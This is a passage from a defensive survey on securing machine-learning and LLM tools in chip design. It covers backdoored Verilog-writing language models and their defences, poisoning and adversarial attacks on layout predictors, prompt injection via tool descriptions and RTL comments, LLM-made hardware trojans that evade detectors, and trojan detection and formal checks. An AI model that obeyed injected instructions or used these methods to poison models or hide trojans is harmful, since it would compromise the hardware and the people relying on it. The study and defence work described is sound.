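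The defence's main weakness is that an attacker who knows about it could put the cue in a genuine requirement. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the small model might then keep the cue, but they did not test such an attack. They did test a more extreme defence, which discards everything in the request except the module's header, which lists its name, inputs and outputs. This reduced attack success to zero but made the tool much less useful, with pass@1 dropping from 46 to 17 per cent.

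The gap is wider than this suggests, because it already includes some known attacks. Yang and colleagues assume that the header is safe, and the model sees the same header with both versions of the request. RTL-Breaker used module and signal names as cues, and these can appear in the header. It also used a Verilog construct as a cue, but the construct is a real requirement, so the small model is supposed to keep it. Yang and colleagues tested only RTL-Breaker's simplest version, in which the cue is a word in the request.

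The defence has to change how the model picks each token, so it suits a model that a company runs on its own machines better than a commercial service that returns only finished text. Yang and colleagues recommend using it first, followed by ordinary tests, formal verification and a search for trojans.

### Fooling a model that looks for printing faults

A foundry prints each layer of a chip by shining light through a mask, and many of the shapes are smaller than the light's wavelength. The light spreads and interferes, so some patterns, called lithographic hotspots, are likely to print badly even though they obey every manufacturing rule. Simulating the optics finds hotspots accurately but takes too long to repeat across a whole chip while the layout is still changing. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to predict which small pieces of layout, known as clips, are hotspots.

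Liu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbation Attacks on ML-based CAD*, imagined a vendor who wants to sell a faulty block of layout to a company that checks it with such a network. Moving the circuit's own shapes could stop the circuit from working, so the attack added only assist features, tiny bars that normally help nearby shapes print. All the added bars followed the manufacturing rules.

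The researchers attacked two networks, one with 9 layers and one with 15. On the smaller network, they made 99.7 per cent of correctly detected hotspots look safe by adding bars that covered an average of 0.3 per cent of the clip. On the larger network, the bars covered 0.5 per cent of the clip. One method succeeded there 85.5 per cent of the time and the other 93.3 per cent. The more successful method queried the network repeatedly, without needing its internal weights, and took about six to eleven minutes per clip.

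These figures need some correction, because the added bar sometimes repaired the hotspot by accident. Liu and colleagues simulated the altered clips and found that in 66 to 86 per cent of cases the network had passed a clip that was still faulty. Even without an attack, the networks missed 28 or 29 per cent of ordinary hotspots, so a company could not have safely relied on them anyway.

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022) later repeated the attack on their own detector in *The Dark Side*, a survey of machine-learning security in EDA, and it succeeded only 17.1 per cent of the time. The success rate evidently depends heavily on the detector and the layouts, so 99.7 per cent is better read as a worst case than as a typical result.

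Liu and colleagues propose that the company attack its own network first. The company generates altered clips, simulates them to find out which are still hotspots, adds those to the training data with the correct label, and retrains the network. On the smaller network, one round reduced the attack's success from 99.7 to 73.6 per cent, and a second reduced it to 37.2 per cent, without changing the network's ordinary accuracy. But at that rate an attacker can still succeed by trying several faulty clips.

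Xie and colleagues also tried a defence that needs less computation. It penalises the network during training when small changes to the input cause abrupt changes in its error. This lowered their 17.1 per cent figure to 14.6 per cent but slightly reduced the network's accuracy.

### Poisoned data with honest labels

An attacker inside the design company can also poison the hotspot detector's training data, because the company trains the detector on its own layouts. *Bias Busters* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) studies a designer who adds a small metal shape to many good layouts, so that the detector learns to associate the shape with safe designs. The designer later puts the same shape in a faulty layout, and the detector passes it.

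This attack is called clean-label poisoning because every label in the training data is correct. The layouts with the shape are safe, so simulating them all again will reveal nothing wrong. The data is misleading because it leaves out faulty layouts that contain the shape.

The researchers trained two detectors on 20,000 clean clips and 2,194 clips containing the shape. When they added the shape to hotspots, one detector classified 81 per cent of them as safe and the other 84 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary clips changed by only about one percentage point.

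General defences against backdoors were poorly suited to this problem. One tries to reconstruct the trigger shape from the trained network, but the pattern it produced looked nothing like the real one. Another prunes the parts of the network that stay inactive on clean data, which requires data the insider could not have tampered with.

The defence in *Bias Busters* adds the missing examples, hotspots that contain the insider's shape, without anyone having to identify the shape or the insider. A program makes up to 500 variants of every training clip by moving the edges of some shapes by a few nanometres, discards those that break the manufacturing rules, and simulates the rest to find hotspots. A few variants of safe clips turn out to be hotspots, and many of those made from clips with the insider's shape still contain it. Training on them keeps the detector from learning to classify a clip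 as safe just because it contains the shape.

With 500 variants per clip, the two detectors missed 3 and 1 per cent of the hotspots that contained the shape, which the paper rounds to "∼0%". The test set had only 106 such hotspots, so the difference between the detectors is about two clips. Even 50 variants per clip reduced the first detector's misses to 8 per cent, and 25 reduced the second's to 5 per cent. Both detectors also became better at recognising ordinary safe clips.

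Preparing the variants takes a moderate amount of computing time. Each one takes about 0.9 seconds, so 500 variants of each of the 22,194 clips would take some 115 days on a single processor thread, or around a day on 115 threads. A company would want more training data anyway, so the defence in *Bias Busters* is easier to recommend than one that is useful only if there is an attacker.

### Predicting congestion from cell positions

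Congestion occurs where more wires need to pass through an area than will fit. A routing program can find it by planning the wires, but a trained model estimates it much sooner, while engineers are still moving cells around. *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors* (Holtz, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested how easily small cell movements could mislead such models.

A routing program first divides the chip into tiles and plans which tiles each wire will cross, ignoring exact positions inside a tile. Holtz and colleagues therefore called a change imperceptible if it moves only a small share of the cells, 1 or 5 per cent in their tests, and keeps each one inside its tile. Such a change leaves the plan and its congestion exactly the same, so a good model's prediction should hardly change.

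Moving 1 per cent of the cells cut the predicted congestion by nearly 90 per cent. One model's congestion score fell from 0.010 to 0.0012, which would lead an engineer to think that a crowded layout had plenty of room. Moving 5 per cent of the cells lowered the score only slightly further. Random movements within the tiles had little effect, so ordinary editing is unlikely to cause such an error, and an attacker has to calculate the movements from the model's weights.

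The researchers also trained the models on layouts altered in this way. After this training, the average prediction stayed close to its original value under attack, but the congestion map was still less accurate than on an unaltered layout. An engineer using the map to decide which cells to move would still lose some time.

An outsider would have trouble carrying out this attack on a congestion model. Xie and colleagues point out that congestion models take their inputs from inside the design company's own flow, whereas a purchased layout goes straight into a hotspot detector. An attacker who can already move cells inside the company's flow could do more damage in other ways.

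### What a compromised model can do to the chip

A poisoned model that writes RTL code can insert a working trojan into the code that all later checks use as their reference. Catching the trojan requires examining the code itself or comparing it with something the model did not write.

Misleading a layout predictor does not add logic to the chip. If the predictor misses congestion, the routing program runs into the problem later, and the company loses days or weeks. If it misses a hotspot, full optical simulation at sign-off can still find the fault. But if the company comes to trust the fast network and skips the slow simulation, the fault reaches the foundry, where it usually ruins some of the chips. A weak spot that barely passes the factory's tests and then wears out early would be worse. If somebody put it there on purpose, it would count as a simple trojan that is always on.

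Xie and colleagues add that a predictor can fail even without an attacker. Circuits differ so much in function and manufacturing process that a model trained on old designs may do badly on new ones. Users may not notice, because measuring the error requires the slow calculation the model was meant to replace. They suggest that a model should give no prediction, or at least a warning, when a layout is too unlike its training data. This would prevent many accidental errors, but it would not stop an attacker who stays close to familiar layouts.

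### Placement models and agents

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on a placement model or on an agent that runs chip-design tools. Recent work on placement focuses on performance. For instance, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) replaces AlphaChip's hand-written reward with one that a model learns from expert layouts. This might allow data poisoning, since whoever supplies the layouts influences which placements the model prefers. Whether an attacker could use it to leave gaps convenient for inserting a trojan is an open question.

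There is more reason to expect trouble with agents, because people have successfully attacked them in other fields. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026), in *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, call this a fundamental weakness of agent systems. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents in general, describes work in which malicious instructions in the descriptions of software tools reliably changed what agents did. Chip-design agents also read tool descriptions, as well as error messages and the comments in purchased RTL code.

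*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) lists injected tool scripts and tampered sign-off rules among the threats to agents that run electronic design automation (EDA) tools. It recommends deterministic checkers, which always give the same result for the same file. Restricting the commands an agent can give also helps. In *AutoEDA* (2025), the agent works through intermediate servers that help produce the scripts for the EDA tools, because language models made too many errors when they wrote the scripts directly. If those servers accepted only a fixed list of commands and settings, a misled agent could do less harm.

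### A procedure for testing the tools

The first check is where the training data came from. For each model, the company should record the base model it was built on, every fine-tuning data set and its supplier, and a hash of each file. It should also record any library the model consults while it works. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), which deals with software, warns that a poisoned library can change the code a model writes even when the model itself is intact. Engineers will probably have to set up these records themselves, because *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) finds that existing standards for agents do not record the tools' exact configuration or the evidence for accepting a result.

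Reading a sample of the data helps only against careless attackers. If 1 per cent of the files are bad, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95,

although the reader must still recognise it. An attacker who cares about only one kind of module might need far fewer bad files. With five among 12,000, the same sample has about a 12 per cent chance of including one. Software can screen the whole collection, and *SafeTune* (2026) describes a filter that looks for unusual circuit structures in the code and suspicious wording in the requests.

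The company should next test the model on tasks that were not in its training data. Public benchmarks are unsuitable for this. Knechtel and colleagues cite a study that found near-total contamination of VerilogEval in most commercial models, meaning that the models had probably been trained on its tasks. The company should write its own tasks, keep them private and replace them regularly.

Probes work best as pairs of requests that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as an adjective, a comment or the name of a signal. Equivalence checking can then show whether the two resulting circuits behave identically. Comparing their speed and number of registers can reveal changes that an equivalence check would miss, such as RTL-Breaker's slow adder and the hidden register in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

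Trying a large vocabulary of single words in this way is feasible, but exhaustive testing becomes impractical when the cue is slightly longer, as it does with a trojan's trigger. Yang and colleagues' model needed about 1.5 seconds to write a module of 512 tokens on one graphics card, so trying 5,000 words with ten kinds of module would take about 21 hours. Trying all 12.5 million pairs of those words would take nearly six years, or three weeks on a hundred cards. Three-word combinations would take about a century on a hundred cards.

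A tester can improve the odds of finding a cue by considering what the attacker wants. According to Mankali and colleagues, a good cue for an attacker is one likely to appear only in the targeted design, so the tester should start with the company's own project names, naming conventions and standard phrases. If 300 randomly chosen probes reveal nothing, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves on less than about 1 per cent of similar requests, but the result provides almost no evidence about requests of a different kind.

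A tester can probe an agent similarly by planting a harmless instruction. The tester could take a purchased block, add a comment telling the reader to create an empty file with a certain name, and check whether the file appears. An agent that obeys the comment is not ready to handle code from outsiders.

The last step is to compare the output of models that different people trained on different data, much as a company can compare the netlists from two synthesis tools. Both models write the same module from the same precise specification, and an equivalence checker looks for differences. The method works best for small modules, such as a privilege check, whose behaviour is fully defined in every clock cycle, since two trojan-free designs may otherwise differ legitimately.

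Two independent models can be hard to find. Yang and colleagues chose CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder for their experiments because most specialised Verilog models are built on one of these three. Two products from different companies may therefore share a base model, and their makers may have fine-tuned them on the same public code. The records from the first step should show any such overlap.

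If the company has enough trusted data, it can train a small reference model and use it to repair a suspect one. Rezakhani and colleagues train the small model on a limited set of clean examples, then adjust the larger, suspect model until its outputs and internal signals on those examples resemble the small model's. They report that this substantially reduces the success of attacks and doesn't require knowing the cue. Knechtel and colleagues describe another remedy, machine unlearning, which alters a model to remove particular things it has learned. After either repair, the company should rerun all its probes, because the repair may weaken a backdoor without removing it.

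Layout predictors are easier to test because the company can check their predictions against the results of optical simulation and the routing program. It can measure a predictor's ordinary error rate by running these checks on a random sample of the layouts the predictor has passed. A random sample is unlikely to include the one clip that an attacker has altered, so every block from an outside vendor should go through full simulation, whatever the predictor reports.

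## Searching the design files for hidden logic

If a trojan is already in the first version of the RTL code, there is no clean version to compare it with. A company that buys a circuit block, or has a model write one, usually faces this problem. A reviewer then has to search the file itself for traits that trojans tend to have: signals that rarely change or are hard to control from outside, logic that no requirement explains, or a resemblance to earlier trojans. Plenty of legitimate circuitry has one of these traits too, so every search method raises false alarms.

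### Tests aimed at rarely active signals

Random tests almost never fire a wide trigger, but a tester can target the rarely active signals that an attacker would use to build one. The tester first simulates the circuit with ordinary inputs and counts how often each internal signal is 0 and how often it is 1. The tester then lists the signals that take one of these values less than, say, 1 per cent of the time, and uses software to search for inputs that force them to their rare values.

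A trigger usually needs several rare values at once, so forcing the signals one at a time is not enough. A list of 1,000 signals contains about 41 billion groups of four. But one test that sets 100 of the signals to their rare values together covers 3.9 million groups, so in principle about 10,600 such tests could cover them all. Some methods therefore look for large sets of rare values that can occur together and use a solver to find an input that produces each set.

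In practice the sets overlap, and finding the inputs is slow. According to *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026), published methods of this kind have substantial overheads on large designs. A trigger that waits for a long sequence of events is even harder to activate, because the tester has to find the whole sequence.

*COVERT* (2026) applies the idea to ready-made processors, whose buyers have neither the design files nor a clean model. Language models write programs that cause rare events inside the processor, based on what causes such events in existing designs.

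### Controllability and observability scores

A reviewer can also estimate how hard a signal is to activate without running any tests. SCOAP, a method from 1980, does this with three numbers per signal. CC0 and CC1 measure the effort of setting the signal to 0 and to 1, and CO measures the effort of making a change in it visible at an output. Inputs of the circuit have CC0 = CC1 = 1, and outputs have CO = 0. For an AND gate with inputs x₁ and x₂ and output y, the rules are

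CC1(y) = CC1(x₁) + CC1(x₂) + 1,

CC0(y) = min[CC0(x₁), CC0(x₂)] + 1,

CO(x₁) = CO(y) + CC1(x₂) + 1.

For an OR gate, the same rules apply with 0 and 1 exchanged.

Take the extra "or" in the privilege check. Let p be the honest result of the check, which is 1 if the processor should allow the access, and treat it as an input. Three AND gates combine four other inputs into a trigger, and an OR gate lets the access through if either p or the trigger is 1:

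g = a AND b, h = c AND d, t = g AND h, out = p OR t.

Setting g to 1 requires both a and b, so CC1(g) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Setting t to 1 requires both g and h, so CC1(t) = 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. A change in t is visible at the output only while p is 0, so CO(t) = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, combine the three numbers into one rarity score,

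R = max(CC0, CC1) + α × CO,

with α between 0.5 and 1. The results for the example are:

| Signal | CC0 | CC1 | CO | R with α = 0.5 | R with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| g, h | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| t (the trigger) | 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| p (the honest check) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| out | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With α = 0.5, the trigger has the highest score. With α = 1, every signal that feeds the trojan scores 9 and the two legitimate signals score 5.

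A trigger that needs 64 bits to be 1 would have a CC1 of 127 if built from two-input gates, because each of the 64 inputs and 63 gates adds 1. The scores are quick to compute because the work grows in proportion to the circuit's size. Popryho and colleagues needed about 16 minutes for a design with 367,000 nodes.

But a harmless circuit that compares two 64-bit numbers can score just as high. COTD, which uses these scores to flag suspicious signals, needs no golden reference or training, but according to *ADVERSARIAL*, it raises many false alarms on test circuitry and on clock gating, which stops the clock in idle parts of a chip. SCOAP can also miss a trigger that spreads its condition over several clock cycles. The usual calculation treats each register's output as a fresh input with a score of 1, so the trigger can look easy to control.

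### Formal checks for unexplained state

A trojan that counts events or waits for a sequence needs registers to store its progress. Formal tools, which prove that statements about a circuit hold for every possible input, can look for registers that affect the chip without a documented reason.

One way to search for hidden logic is to write a rule for each important register. For example, a rule might be that the privilege mode bit changes from 0 to 1 only on a reset, an interrupt or an exception. A formal verification tool then either proves the rule or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that breaks it.

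A broader check compares two copies of the circuit and doesn't need a rule for each register. The engineer lists the registers that the specification explains. Both copies receive the same inputs and start with the same values in the listed registers, but the other registers may start with different values. If the outputs can ever differ, an unlisted register is influencing them, and the tool's counterexample shows how. That register will often be an ordinary buffer, which the engineer can explain and add to the list, but a trojan's counter would have no such explanation.

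This check misses a trojan that reacts immediately to a single input value, because such a trojan stores nothing. It also misses a register that never affects an output, such as the hidden one in Yang and colleagues' tests of backdoored code-writing models. A simple search for unread registers would find that one.

Long counters are a problem for tools that examine only a limited number of clock cycles. A 40-bit counter running at 1 GHz takes more than a trillion cycles, or about 18 minutes, to fill, and such a tool may examine only a hundred. Letting the tool start from any register values solves this, because it can start with the counter almost full. However, it may also start from values that the real chip could never reach, which engineers have to rule out by hand.

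The two-copy check works well on a small block with a simple job, such as an encryption core whose output should depend only on the key and the data. It is harder to use on larger blocks because, according to Popryho and colleagues, the number of possible states grows rapidly and the rules take effort to write and maintain. When a rule is broken, engineers may also have to search a large region of circuitry. Formal tools can rule out trojans only if the specification covers every permitted behaviour, which is realistic for few designs.

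### Graph neural networks and the Trust-Hub circuits

Learned detectors train on examples instead of using written rules. Most of these examples come from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits in which researchers have inserted known trojans.

A graph neural network represents the circuit as a graph, with a node for each signal or operation and a link wherever one depends on another. A list of numbers describes each node. Each layer of the network updates every node's numbers using those of its neighbours, so after two layers a node's numbers reflect everything within two links of it. The network then combines the numbers from all the nodes and estimates whether the circuit contains a trojan.

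In *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025), Thorat, Hasan and colleagues trained several such networks on RTL code from Trust-Hub and an open RISC-V processor. The best had two layers, with a precision (the share of its alarms that were real) of 98.66 per cent and a recall (the share of infected designs it caught) of 92.30 per cent. Deeper networks of the same type did worse, and recall fell to 70.7 per cent with five layers.

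The precision figure depends heavily on the mix of test designs. Of the 51 designs, 40 contained trojans, so a program that flagged everything would have had a precision of 78 per cent. The published figures imply an average of about half a false alarm among the 11 clean designs, or a rate of roughly 5 per cent. But 11 designs are far too few to measure this rate. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on them could wrongly flag up to 24 per cent of clean designs in general, at 95 per cent confidence.

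### Why high scores do not carry over to real chips

Trust-Hub often contains several versions of one host circuit, each with a different trojan. A detector that has seen one version in training can do well on another by recognising the host. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured this effect on 16 netlists built from five hosts. Among hosts with more than one version, 46,626 of the 46,628 clean gates shared a name with a gate in another version.

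The researchers kept the detectors fixed and changed only how they separated training data from test data. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

| What the researchers withheld from training | F1, random forest | F1, XGBoost | Trojan gates found by the random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all gates | 0.914 | 0.946 | 85% |
| One whole netlist | 0.636 | 0.732 | 57% |
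| Every version of one host | 0.460 | 0.464 | 39% |

Withholding every version of a host from training best matches a reviewer's situation, because a new chip is not a variant of a training example. In that test, the random forest also flagged 0.31 per cent of the clean gates, which would mean about 31,000 false alarms on a chip with ten million gates. Scores fell for all five hosts, but five is too few to measure the size of the drop precisely. Both detectors use decision trees rather than graph networks, but any learned detector could exploit the repeated hosts because they are in the data.

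Detection is also harder in large designs. In November 2025, Popryho and colleagues tested three leading graph-based detectors, all trained on Trust-Hub, on seven designs with between 30,000 and 1.78 million nodes. HW2VEC could not process the four largest, and on a smaller design with 212,000 nodes it did no better than chance at finding the rarest signals. Netwise handled the medium designs but performed worse on the large ones. NetVGE could process the largest designs, but with an accuracy of only 49 to 70 per cent. The same research group had developed Netwise and NetVGE, so it had no incentive to understate their performance.

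A trojan's trigger may be dozens of steps away from its payload, and each layer of a graph neural network lets a node receive information from only one step further away. If every node leads to four new ones, ten layers take in about a million nodes, so the network soon runs out of memory as layers are added. Cutting the circuit into pieces saves memory but can separate the trigger from the payload. Popryho and colleagues conclude that more training data alone would not solve this problem.

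For safety, the test used structures that looked like trojans but left the chip's behaviour unchanged. A real payload must have some effect, which might make it easier to detect. Even so, the difference in scale is hard to dismiss, because most public benchmarks have thousands of gates and commercial chips have millions.

### Hand-written rules and a ranking method

In 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence organised a contest to find ten known types of trojan in netlists. The organisers supplied labelled examples and encouraged machine learning. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, instead wrote a rule for nearly every type and called the result LoRD. One rule matches a group of registers that stores the previous input, a circuit that compares that input with fixed values, and a single register that then controls a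 reset. This structure remains after synthesis software rearranges the gates.

On the contest's 40 hidden netlists with trojans, LoRD located the trojan gates with an average F1 of 0.957, compared with 0.886 for the top five teams. A small language model trained on the contest's 30 public netlists reached only 0.254, even though the researchers used the version trained for the right group of trojans on each netlist. It found most of the trojan gates but flagged about four clean gates for every trojan gate. LoRD also correctly classed 19 of the 20 clean netlists (95 per cent) as clean, compared with 70 per cent for the top teams, and processed all 60 files in under a minute.

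LoRD works like a virus scanner, with signatures for ten types of trojan that were all known in advance. Some of its rules also assume that the wires of one bus still share a name. An attacker may get past it by inventing a new type of trojan or renaming the wires. The rules are still worth running because they are fast and catch anyone who reuses a published trojan.

*ADVERSARIAL* (July 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of trojans. It first rewrites the netlist as an and-inverter graph, in which every gate is a two-input AND and wires that invert a signal are marked. For example, "p OR t" becomes "NOT (NOT p AND NOT t)". This reduces dozens of cell types to four kinds of connection, depending on which input of the gate the wire enters and whether it inverts the signal. The conversion also merges identical pieces of logic.

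A model then learns to predict which connections exist in this chip. It scores connections higher if they resemble many others. The output lists all gates, most unusual first. Because the model learns from the chip under review, it does not depend on Trust-Hub. Its running time grows nearly in proportion to the chip's size.

The largest test design had 9.87 million nodes, 171 of them belonging to trojans. A reviewer who inspected the top 10 per cent of the list would find 154 of the 171 but would have to look at nearly a million nodes. In one of the small Trust-Hub circuits, the top 10 per cent contained every trojan gate, while in another it contained only 10 per cent of them, no better than picking gates at random. On average, a trojan gate had an 84 per cent chance of ranking above a clean one.

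These figures may understate how useful the list is, since a reviewer who finds one trojan gate can follow the wires to the rest. In one circuit of 1,017 nodes, the first of six trojan gates was 34th on the list, while a random order would put it at about 145th. But the Trust-Hub circuits lack the test circuitry found in commercial chips, and that circuitry also looks unusual. Popryho and colleagues recommend first removing test circuitry from the list, which gives an attacker a reason to make a trojan look like test circuitry.

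### Language models reading code

Language models can read RTL code directly and explain what they find. In *LLM for SoC Security* (2023), GPT-4 detected trojans with 81 per cent accuracy, while its predecessor had trouble fitting an entire encryption circuit into its input. TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate* describes PEARL, a University of Missouri system that gives a general-purpose model a few examples, or none, and asks whether a piece of Verilog contains a trojan. PEARL's accuracy on Trust-Hub and another public collection was up to 97 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 91 per cent with DeepSeek-V2.

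A language model may have seen Trust-Hub's public trojans, labels included, during its training. *TrojanWhisper* (Badawy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could still find trojans after the code was altered to look different. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both found every trojan in the original code without a false alarm. Gemini did the same on the altered code, but GPT-4o's recall fell to 85.7 per cent, which is six out of seven and suggests a very small test. The models also identified most of the lines that formed a trigger but fewer than half of those that formed a payload. Both models are old, and newer ones presumably read Verilog better, so weak models are a smaller worry than public test sets.

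Tests on ordinary bugs give a better measurement of false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) collected 114 specifications, each with a correct module and a faulty one, and showed twelve language models one module at a time. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 1.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8 per cent for GPT-4.1. Some models misapplied the rules of Verilog, and others added requirements that were not in the specification.

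Asking GPT-4.1 to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict raised its accuracy from 70 to 86 per cent. Asking the same model five times and taking a majority vote did not help, because 93 to 94 per cent of modules received five identical answers, so a model that was wrong about a module usually repeated the error.

Trojans should be harder to find than Mahmud's bugs. Every faulty module in the benchmark failed its tests, so its main function was visibly wrong, whereas a module with a trojan works correctly until the trigger fires. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs. Trust-Hub's trojans are also artificial, so results on them may overstate how well a detector would find real trojans.

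### Trojans made with language models

Contests have shown that making new trojans no longer takes much expertise. New York University ran a student competition over two years in which teams used language models to put working trojans into open-source designs. According to NYU Tandon's *Hammond Pearce*, some teams automated the whole process, and two undergraduate teams with little knowledge of chip design produced vulnerabilities of medium to high severity. RPI's *Team TitanBreakers Places Third in 2025 CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenges* (2025) reports that the competition ran again in 2025.

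A contest at the HOST hardware-security conference in 2026 also tested defence. The rules in IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* gave each team a week to make trojans and, later, a week to hunt for the other teams' trojans, using only language models for both. The organisers do not appear to have published how many trojans the teams found. Those results would be useful because neither side could rely on familiar examples.

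*TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides such numbers for graph networks. The researchers began with 14 trojans that language models had made in earlier work. GNN4TJ, a well-known detector, caught none of them, even after the researchers retrained it on 884 clean designs and 3,536 infected ones. They then trained four separate networks, one for each type of trojan, and raised an alarm if any of the four did. This caught 7 of the 14, or 6 of 10 if we exclude the type that makes subtle changes to existing logic. They give no false-alarm rate for the combination. If each network had a rate of 1 per cent and they erred independently, the combined rate would be about 4 per cent.

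Next, they had three language models make new trojans for three small designs, using the improved detector's verdicts as feedback. Of 36 attempts, 22 (61 per cent) ended with a trojan that the detector passed as clean. At least one model succeeded in 10 of the 12 tasks. In nine of the 14 failed attempts, the model never produced code that compiled, so the detector stopped only 5 of the 27 trojans it examined. Some of the 22 may be harmless, though, since they describe checking that the code compiles but not testing whether each trojan fires.

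Defenders should keep a detector's verdicts private, because an attacker who can query the detector can keep revising a trojan until it passes. If the detector is published, anyone can query it.

An attacker can also target the detector. Sreekumar and colleagues cite AttackGNN, which evades graph-based detectors by changing a circuit's structure. Another group's attack, PoisonedGNN, poisons the training data so that a graph network treats any circuit with a certain harmless pattern as clean. Small training sets make poisoning easier. In a collection like TROJAN-GUARD's, with 11 clean designs, anyone who contributes one of them supplies 9 per cent of the clean examples.

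### How many alarms are real

Test sets contain many trojans, but a company's incoming designs probably contain very few, and this changes what an alarm means. Let b be the share of designs with a trojan, r the detector's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

r × b / [r × b + f × (1 − b)].

TROJAN-GUARD has a recall of 92.3 per cent. Suppose its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent and one design in 1,000 has a trojan. Out of a million designs, it would detect 923 of the 1,000 infected ones and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only 923 of the 10,913 alarms, or about 8.5 per cent, would be real.

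The assumed 1 per cent is optimistic. With the same recall, the measured false-alarm rates give much lower shares:

| False-alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Assumption | 8.5% |
| 1.8% | Best language model in Mahmud's tests, on ordinary bugs | 4.9% |
| 5% | LoRD, which flagged 1 of 20 clean netlists | 1.8% |
| 30% | Top five teams in the Cadence contest | 0.3% |

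Nobody knows what share of chip designs contain trojans. If it is one in 100,000, and a detector wrongly flags only 1 per cent of clean designs, fewer than one in 1,000 of its alarms will be real.

A second check makes a flag much more reliable if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a company takes only the flagged designs and runs another method on them, with the same recall and the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate. If the two methods' errors are unrelated, about 90 per cent of the designs that both flag really contain a trojan, though overall recall falls to 85 per cent. Two graph networks trained on Trust-Hub would not have unrelated errors, and neither would one language model asked twice, but a formal check and a language model might.

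### What to do with an alarm

Since most alarms are false, the reviewer should start with quick checks. The first is to find the exact lines or gates that caused the alarm and ask which requirement they serve. Test circuitry, clock gating and wide comparisons cause many alarms, and the engineer who wrote the block can usually explain why they are there. If a model wrote the block, its explanation is not evidence, so the reviewer has to find the reason in the specification.

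If no reason turns up, the next step is to try to activate the suspicious logic. A formal tool can search for a sequence of inputs that sets the suspected trigger to 1, and a simulation of that sequence shows what happens next. A contest run by OneSpin, a maker of formal tools, required this kind of proof. Entrants had to submit a recording of the signals that activated each trojan they reported, according to Electronics World's *OneSpin names winners for its hardware trust and security challenge*. Logic that the search fails to activate may still be a trojan, because the search may have been too short.

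Even a confirmed finding may be harmless. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had language models examine the module that receives configuration requests in NVIDIA's open-source AI accelerator. The models identified a missing privilege check and wrote tests for it. In simulation, 30 of the 31 test requests reached the accelerator's internal units without any check. The code does lack the check, but whether that is a weakness depends on the rest of the chip, which may block such requests before they reach the accelerator.

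The reviewer does not need to prove malice, because a few lines of RTL code are easy to remove before manufacture. If the block still meets every requirement without the suspicious logic, the company can leave it out. It should keep the original file as evidence and look for similar logic in everything else from the same source, including other code by the same model.

### What to do with silence

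Passing the check is also weaker evidence that a design is clean than it seems. With the figures used above, a design that passes has about one chance in 13,000 of containing a trojan, down from one in 1,000, but this holds only for trojans like those in the test set. If the attacker has refined the trojan against the detector and evades it as often as in *TrojanGYM*, 61 per cent of the time, the chance is about one in 1,600, so the check has reduced the risk only a little.

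A company can measure how much to trust a detector that finds nothing in its chip design. Engineers make a copy of the design, add harmless structures that imitate triggers and payloads, as Popryho and colleagues did, and count how many the detector finds. If it finds 27 out of 30, a clean result on the real design is some evidence that it contains no trojans of that type. If it finds only three, the detector does not work on a design of this size. Engineers must keep the copy well away from the files that go to the foundry.

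The reviewer should record which version of the files each method examined, which parts it skipped, and which types of trojan it has been shown to find. The blocks that matter most to security, such as the privilege check, are usually small enough for a formal proof and should have one whether or not a detector has flagged them.

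## Proving that the layout matches the RTL code

Engineers can check a layout even if nobody can explain it, because the proof compares the finished layout with the RTL code and doesn't depend on how the layout was produced. Lööw (2021) argues in *Lutsig* that if a second program proves that a synthesis tool's output matches its input, users have to trust only that program, not the tool.

Linking a chip's RTL code to its layout file takes three checks. Equivalence checking compares the code with the netlist, and a layout-versus-schematic check compares the netlist with the layout. Design-rule checks confirm that the foundry can print the layout as drawn.

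### Equivalence checking step by step

The checker first pairs the registers in the RTL code with their counterparts in the netlist. The mode bit in the privilege check, for example, is a register in the RTL code and a storage cell in the netlist, usually with a similar name. The logic between registers has no memory, so its outputs depend only on its current inputs. *MEC*, a paper on a checker for reprogrammable chips, notes that if a tool doesn't change the registers, comparing the logic between them is enough. The two versions can never diverge if they start with the same register values and each pair of registers always gets the same next value from the same current values and inputs.

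For each pair of registers or outputs, the checker feeds the same inputs to both versions of the logic. It joins the two results with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its inputs differ. An OR gate can combine many of these XOR outputs into a single signal, z. Engineers call the whole circuit a miter.

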